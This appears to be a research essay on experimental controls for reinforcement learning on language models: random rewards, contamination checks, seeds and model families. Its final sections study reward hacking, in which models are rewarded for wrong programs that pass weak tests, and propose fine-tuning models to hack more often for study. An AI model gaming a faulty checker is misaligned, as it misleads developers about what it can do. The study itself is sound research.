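A format-only reward helps estimate how much a model gains from putting its answer where the checker reads it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, this reward also increased the use of code, so the 13.8-point gain doesn't measure the effect of layout alone. Researchers can check the effect of layout with less compute by scoring saved responses from before and after training with a more lenient checker.

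### The OLMo 3 contamination check

Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards to check whether OLMo 3's training data contained the test questions. They had already filtered their reinforcement-learning prompts against the pretraining, mid-training and test data. They trained the base model on those prompts with random rewards of 0 or 1. They reasoned that this training should raise scores by bringing out memorized solutions if the earlier data overlapped much with the tests. Scores on every benchmark fell or stayed flat apart from random fluctuations. They took this as evidence that they had removed the overlap.

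The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably random rewards raise a contaminated model's scores. Suppose, for illustration, that they do so in 60% of runs on a contaminated model and 20% of runs on a clean one. A run with no gain then has a probability of 40% if the model is contaminated and 80% if it is clean, so it only halves the odds of contamination. Nobody has measured the real percentages for OLMo 3.

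Mao and colleagues found that random rewards raised OLMo 3 7B's score by more than ten points in four of eight runs on newly generated arithmetic, where the model couldn't simply have recalled the test answers. A gain in the OLMo 3 developers' check therefore wouldn't have proved contamination.

Random rewards can evidently change OLMo 3, so its flat scores don't mean that it is immune to them. Half of Mao and colleagues' runs didn't gain that much either, so a single flat run would be weak evidence. Their arithmetic problems were also much easier than competition mathematics, and they trained only a small set of added weights.

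The developers' setup may have made a gain less likely, even with contaminated data. They chose prompts that suited the base model, so training had less template damage to repair, and repairing such damage probably accounted for most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain. They also raised GRPO's upper clipping limit, which would probably weaken the effect of random rewards if, as Shao and colleagues argue, clipping helps those rewards strengthen existing behaviors.

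Clay and colleagues interpret the same flat result differently, citing it when they describe OLMo 3 as lacking Qwen2.5-Math's strong mathematical prior. The data could be clean and the prior weak, but either could produce flat scores, so the result doesn't establish which was responsible.

A positive control would make the check more convincing. The developers could train a copy of OLMo 3 on some of the test questions, then give the copy and the original the same random rewards. If only the copy improved, and did so on the planted questions, the original's flat result would be much stronger evidence that it hadn't been trained on the test questions. Searching the public training data is still the better way to find exact copies of test questions, but random rewards could be more useful for detecting reworded ones, which a text search can miss.

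### The best prompt and new problems

It makes sense to first test the original model with a suitable prompt, because this requires no training. Chandak and colleagues argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given worked examples or asked to reason step by step. If it doesn't, training may still have made the model more convenient to use, but the score isn't evidence of better reasoning.

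Ettinger and colleagues wrote a simple prompt for each subject, using the untrained model's pass@k to choose among the options. These prompts worked much better than the usual templates for finished chat models, because OLMo 3's earlier training data had left out most special formatting. Researchers should choose prompts using problems that aren't in the test and also try several prompts on the trained model.

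The scoring program can distort the baseline as much as the prompt can, and OLMo 3 was affected as well as OLMo 2. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B scored 15.5% on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but 53% when they ignored everything after its first answer.

A gain on problems created after the model's training is good evidence against memorized answers, but it doesn't rule out elicitation, since the model can apply a method it already knew to a new problem. If the gain disappears on new problems, memorization is only one possible cause, as the results on AIME 2025 and RandomCalculation showed. To reduce this ambiguity, researchers can match old and new problems for wording and for the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning.

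New problems also stop being new once later models are released. AIME 2025 is newer than the Qwen2.5 models that Shao and colleagues tested, but OLMo 3 came out after that exam, so its developers had to rely on filtering instead of dates. *Checking the Checkers* warns that tests older than a model can make any reward look useful.

### A second family

If a method also works on a second family, it probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to the first. If it fails, it doesn't work on language models in general, but a narrower claim may still be right, because the second family may lack a skill the method needs. For example, Llama did much worse than Qwen on Countdown puzzles until Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned it on solutions that demonstrated checking and backtracking.

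Researchers should therefore also train the second family with correct rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed to beat its best-of-16 score on new arithmetic even with correct rewards, so its failure with random rewards is weak evidence about random rewards in particular. If the correct reward works and the proposed one doesn't, the next step is to teach the model the skill it seems to lack and repeat the test.

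A single model can also be unrepresentative of its family. The Llama model that gained from random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation* behaved quite differently from ordinary Llama models.

Agreement between model families is weaker evidence when they share training text. Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen text in OLMo 3's mid-training and also trained the model to prefer responses from Qwen3 32B over those from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. During reinforcement learning, a Qwen3 model scored OLMo 3's answers to chat prompts. If the finished OLMo 3 and Qwen3 react to a reward in the same way, we can't treat them as two independent cases.

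A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If the results from *n* families have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent families. With three families and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.5. Nobody knows the actual correlation, but researchers can choose families that share little synthetic text and report which models wrote it.

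### Checkpoints and repeated seeds

Comparing two checkpoints of one model is a better test of mid-training's effect than comparing two model families, because the checkpoints are more alike. But comparing checkpoints from before and after mid-training doesn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the falling learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing two early versions of OLMo 3 that had both been through mid-training. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the version with too little reasoning data didn't backtrack or check its work, and its responses didn't get longer. Developers can use this kind of test to choose a data mix, although the difference in data affects the model's prior as well as how well it learns from a reward.

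Results from one checkpoint may not apply to the next. Random rewards helped OLMo 2 early in mid-training but made it worse on average at the end.

Experiments need several random seeds even when the rewards are correct. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo 2 four times with correct rewards after 9 billion tokens of mid-training. Three runs ended between 22.5% and 26.5%, and the fourth reached 90.5%. A researcher who ran only one would most likely have concluded that reinforcement learning barely works on this checkpoint.

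When none of *n* runs succeeds, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

$$1-0.025^{1/n}$$

If random rewards fail to improve a model in every run, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for their success rate still extends up to 71% with three runs, 37% with eight and 11% with 32. A few failed runs therefore can't show that random rewards never work on a model. Testing each run on more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how other runs would turn out.

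### Subtracting the random-reward gain

Shao and colleagues report that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The 7.7-point difference may not measure how much mathematics the model learned.

In this setup, replacing random feedback with correct feedback raised the final score by 7.7 points, from 70.8% to 78.5%. Both runs started at 49.4%, so their gains also differ by 7.7 points. A better prompt for the untrained model would shrink both gains but leave this difference unchanged.

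That isn't the amount the model learned. Let *L* be the gain from new learning with correct rewards, $E_c$ and $E_r$ the gains from elicitation with correct and random rewards, and *D* any damage from random updates. If random rewards teach nothing new,

$$7.7=L+(E_c-E_r)+D$$

*L* equals 7.7 only if the two rewards elicit equally large gains and the random one does no damage. Suppose there is no damage, so that $E_r$ is 21.4. The same 7.7-point difference is then compatible with a lot of learning or none. If correct rewards elicit only 12 points, *L* is 17.1, and if they elicit all 29.1 points, *L* is zero.

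Random and correct rewards seem to work differently, since switching from prose to code accounted for far more of the gain from random rewards than of the gain from correct ones. Random rewards may also have done some harm, because accuracy fell slightly on problems the model kept solving in code.

Chance differences between seeds can also distort the comparison. If final scores for each reward have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, nearly as large as the result. Averaging five runs per reward reduces this to about 3.2. The variation can be far greater. In Mao and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3 late in mid-training, both correct-reward runs reached 100%, while the random-reward runs ended between 4% and 90%, so the subtraction gives between 10 and 96 points depending on which random run is used.

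A ceiling on scores also narrows the gap between the correct-reward and random-reward runs. After 150 steps, the correct-reward run was at 78.2% and the random-reward run at 65.0%, a gap of 13.2 points. By step 300 the gap was 7.7 points, almost entirely because the random-reward run had kept improving while the other had levelled off. Alibaba's Instruct version reached 82.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. If that is a rough ceiling, the random-reward run ended only 12.1 points below it, and the correct-reward run gained 7.7 of those points.

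A more informative experiment would train several models with each reward, then have the untrained, random-reward and correct-reward models answer every test problem once in code and once in prose. Since the models couldn't gain by switching methods, any remaining improvement would suggest that they had learned to use the required method better. Tidier answers or memorization could also contribute, so the test should include new problems to help rule out memorization.

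### Applying the controls to reward hacking

In a study of reward hacking, training with a repaired checker is a more useful comparison than training with a random reward. Researchers also need to know how often the model exploits the faulty checker before training.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, varied both the reward and the model family to study wrong programs that pass weak tests. The study used 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. In one condition, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with five seeds in each condition, then repeated the design with small DeepSeek and Llama models.

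Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. From the first training steps onward, the share of these programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The untrained models also produced the same wrong outputs, so the reward was probably selecting existing mistakes instead of teaching the models to exploit the tests.

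The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but had little effect on performance on new tasks, where the models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. This applies to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and longer training could have a different effect.

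The stronger tests were also imperfect. For most tasks, they shared no test cases with the originals, so some programs could fail them for reasons other than a bug. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs in the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the stronger tests, and found that about 48% were wrong.

Detecting rare exploits requires far more samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs with probability *p*, one needs about 3/*p* responses, or 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000. A researcher who finds none in 1,000 responses can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

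Measuring the rate doesn't establish that it determines the outcome. For that, researchers can raise or lower it by fine-tuning, as Clay and colleagues did with their film quotation. A hacking study could similarly compare four versions of each model:

- the original
- one fine-tuned on solutions that include some hacks
- one fine-tuned to avoid the hack
- one fine-tuned on the same number of honest solutions

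The honest version is needed because any fine-tuning can change a model. Each version would then go through reinforcement learning with the faulty checker and, separately, with the repaired one.

If Llama hacks only after its exploit rate has been raised, it was probably unlikely to find the hack before, rather than resistant to it. If it still doesn't hack, researchers should check whether its attempts actually pass the faulty checker. If the version trained to avoid the hack doesn't hack, the result is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have removed some of the programming skill that the hack requires, or the model may still be able to discover other hacks.

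### Reporting and cost

Zhang's study is also a good example of how to report results from several families. Zhang chose the DeepSeek model as the deciding test of replication before collecting any data on it, and labelled every claim as planned or exploratory. The main findings replicated in the other families, but an exploratory one did not. In the Qwen model, tasks with weak tests seemed to improve less when those tests supplied the reward, but one of the other families showed the opposite trend and the other had too little data. If the study had used only Qwen, this finding could easily have been mistaken for a general result.

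Training several families takes a lot of compute but is feasible. Shao and colleagues needed about a day on eight A100 processors per run, so three families with three rewards and five seeds would take about 45 machine-days. Ettinger and colleagues took six days to repeat the reinforcement learning for their 7B reasoning model, even after making their software faster. They describe using nine machines for a model of this size, so one run would take 54 machine-days on newer processors. They also say that cost prevented them from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms.

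A run with random rewards takes almost as much computation as one with real rewards, because most of the computation goes into generating responses. Mao and colleagues reduced the computation per run by training only a small set of added weights and limiting arithmetic responses to 96 tokens. This let them complete 932 runs in their main experiments, enough to see both whether random rewards can work and how often they do. The frequencies may differ when researchers train all of a model's weights on long solutions.
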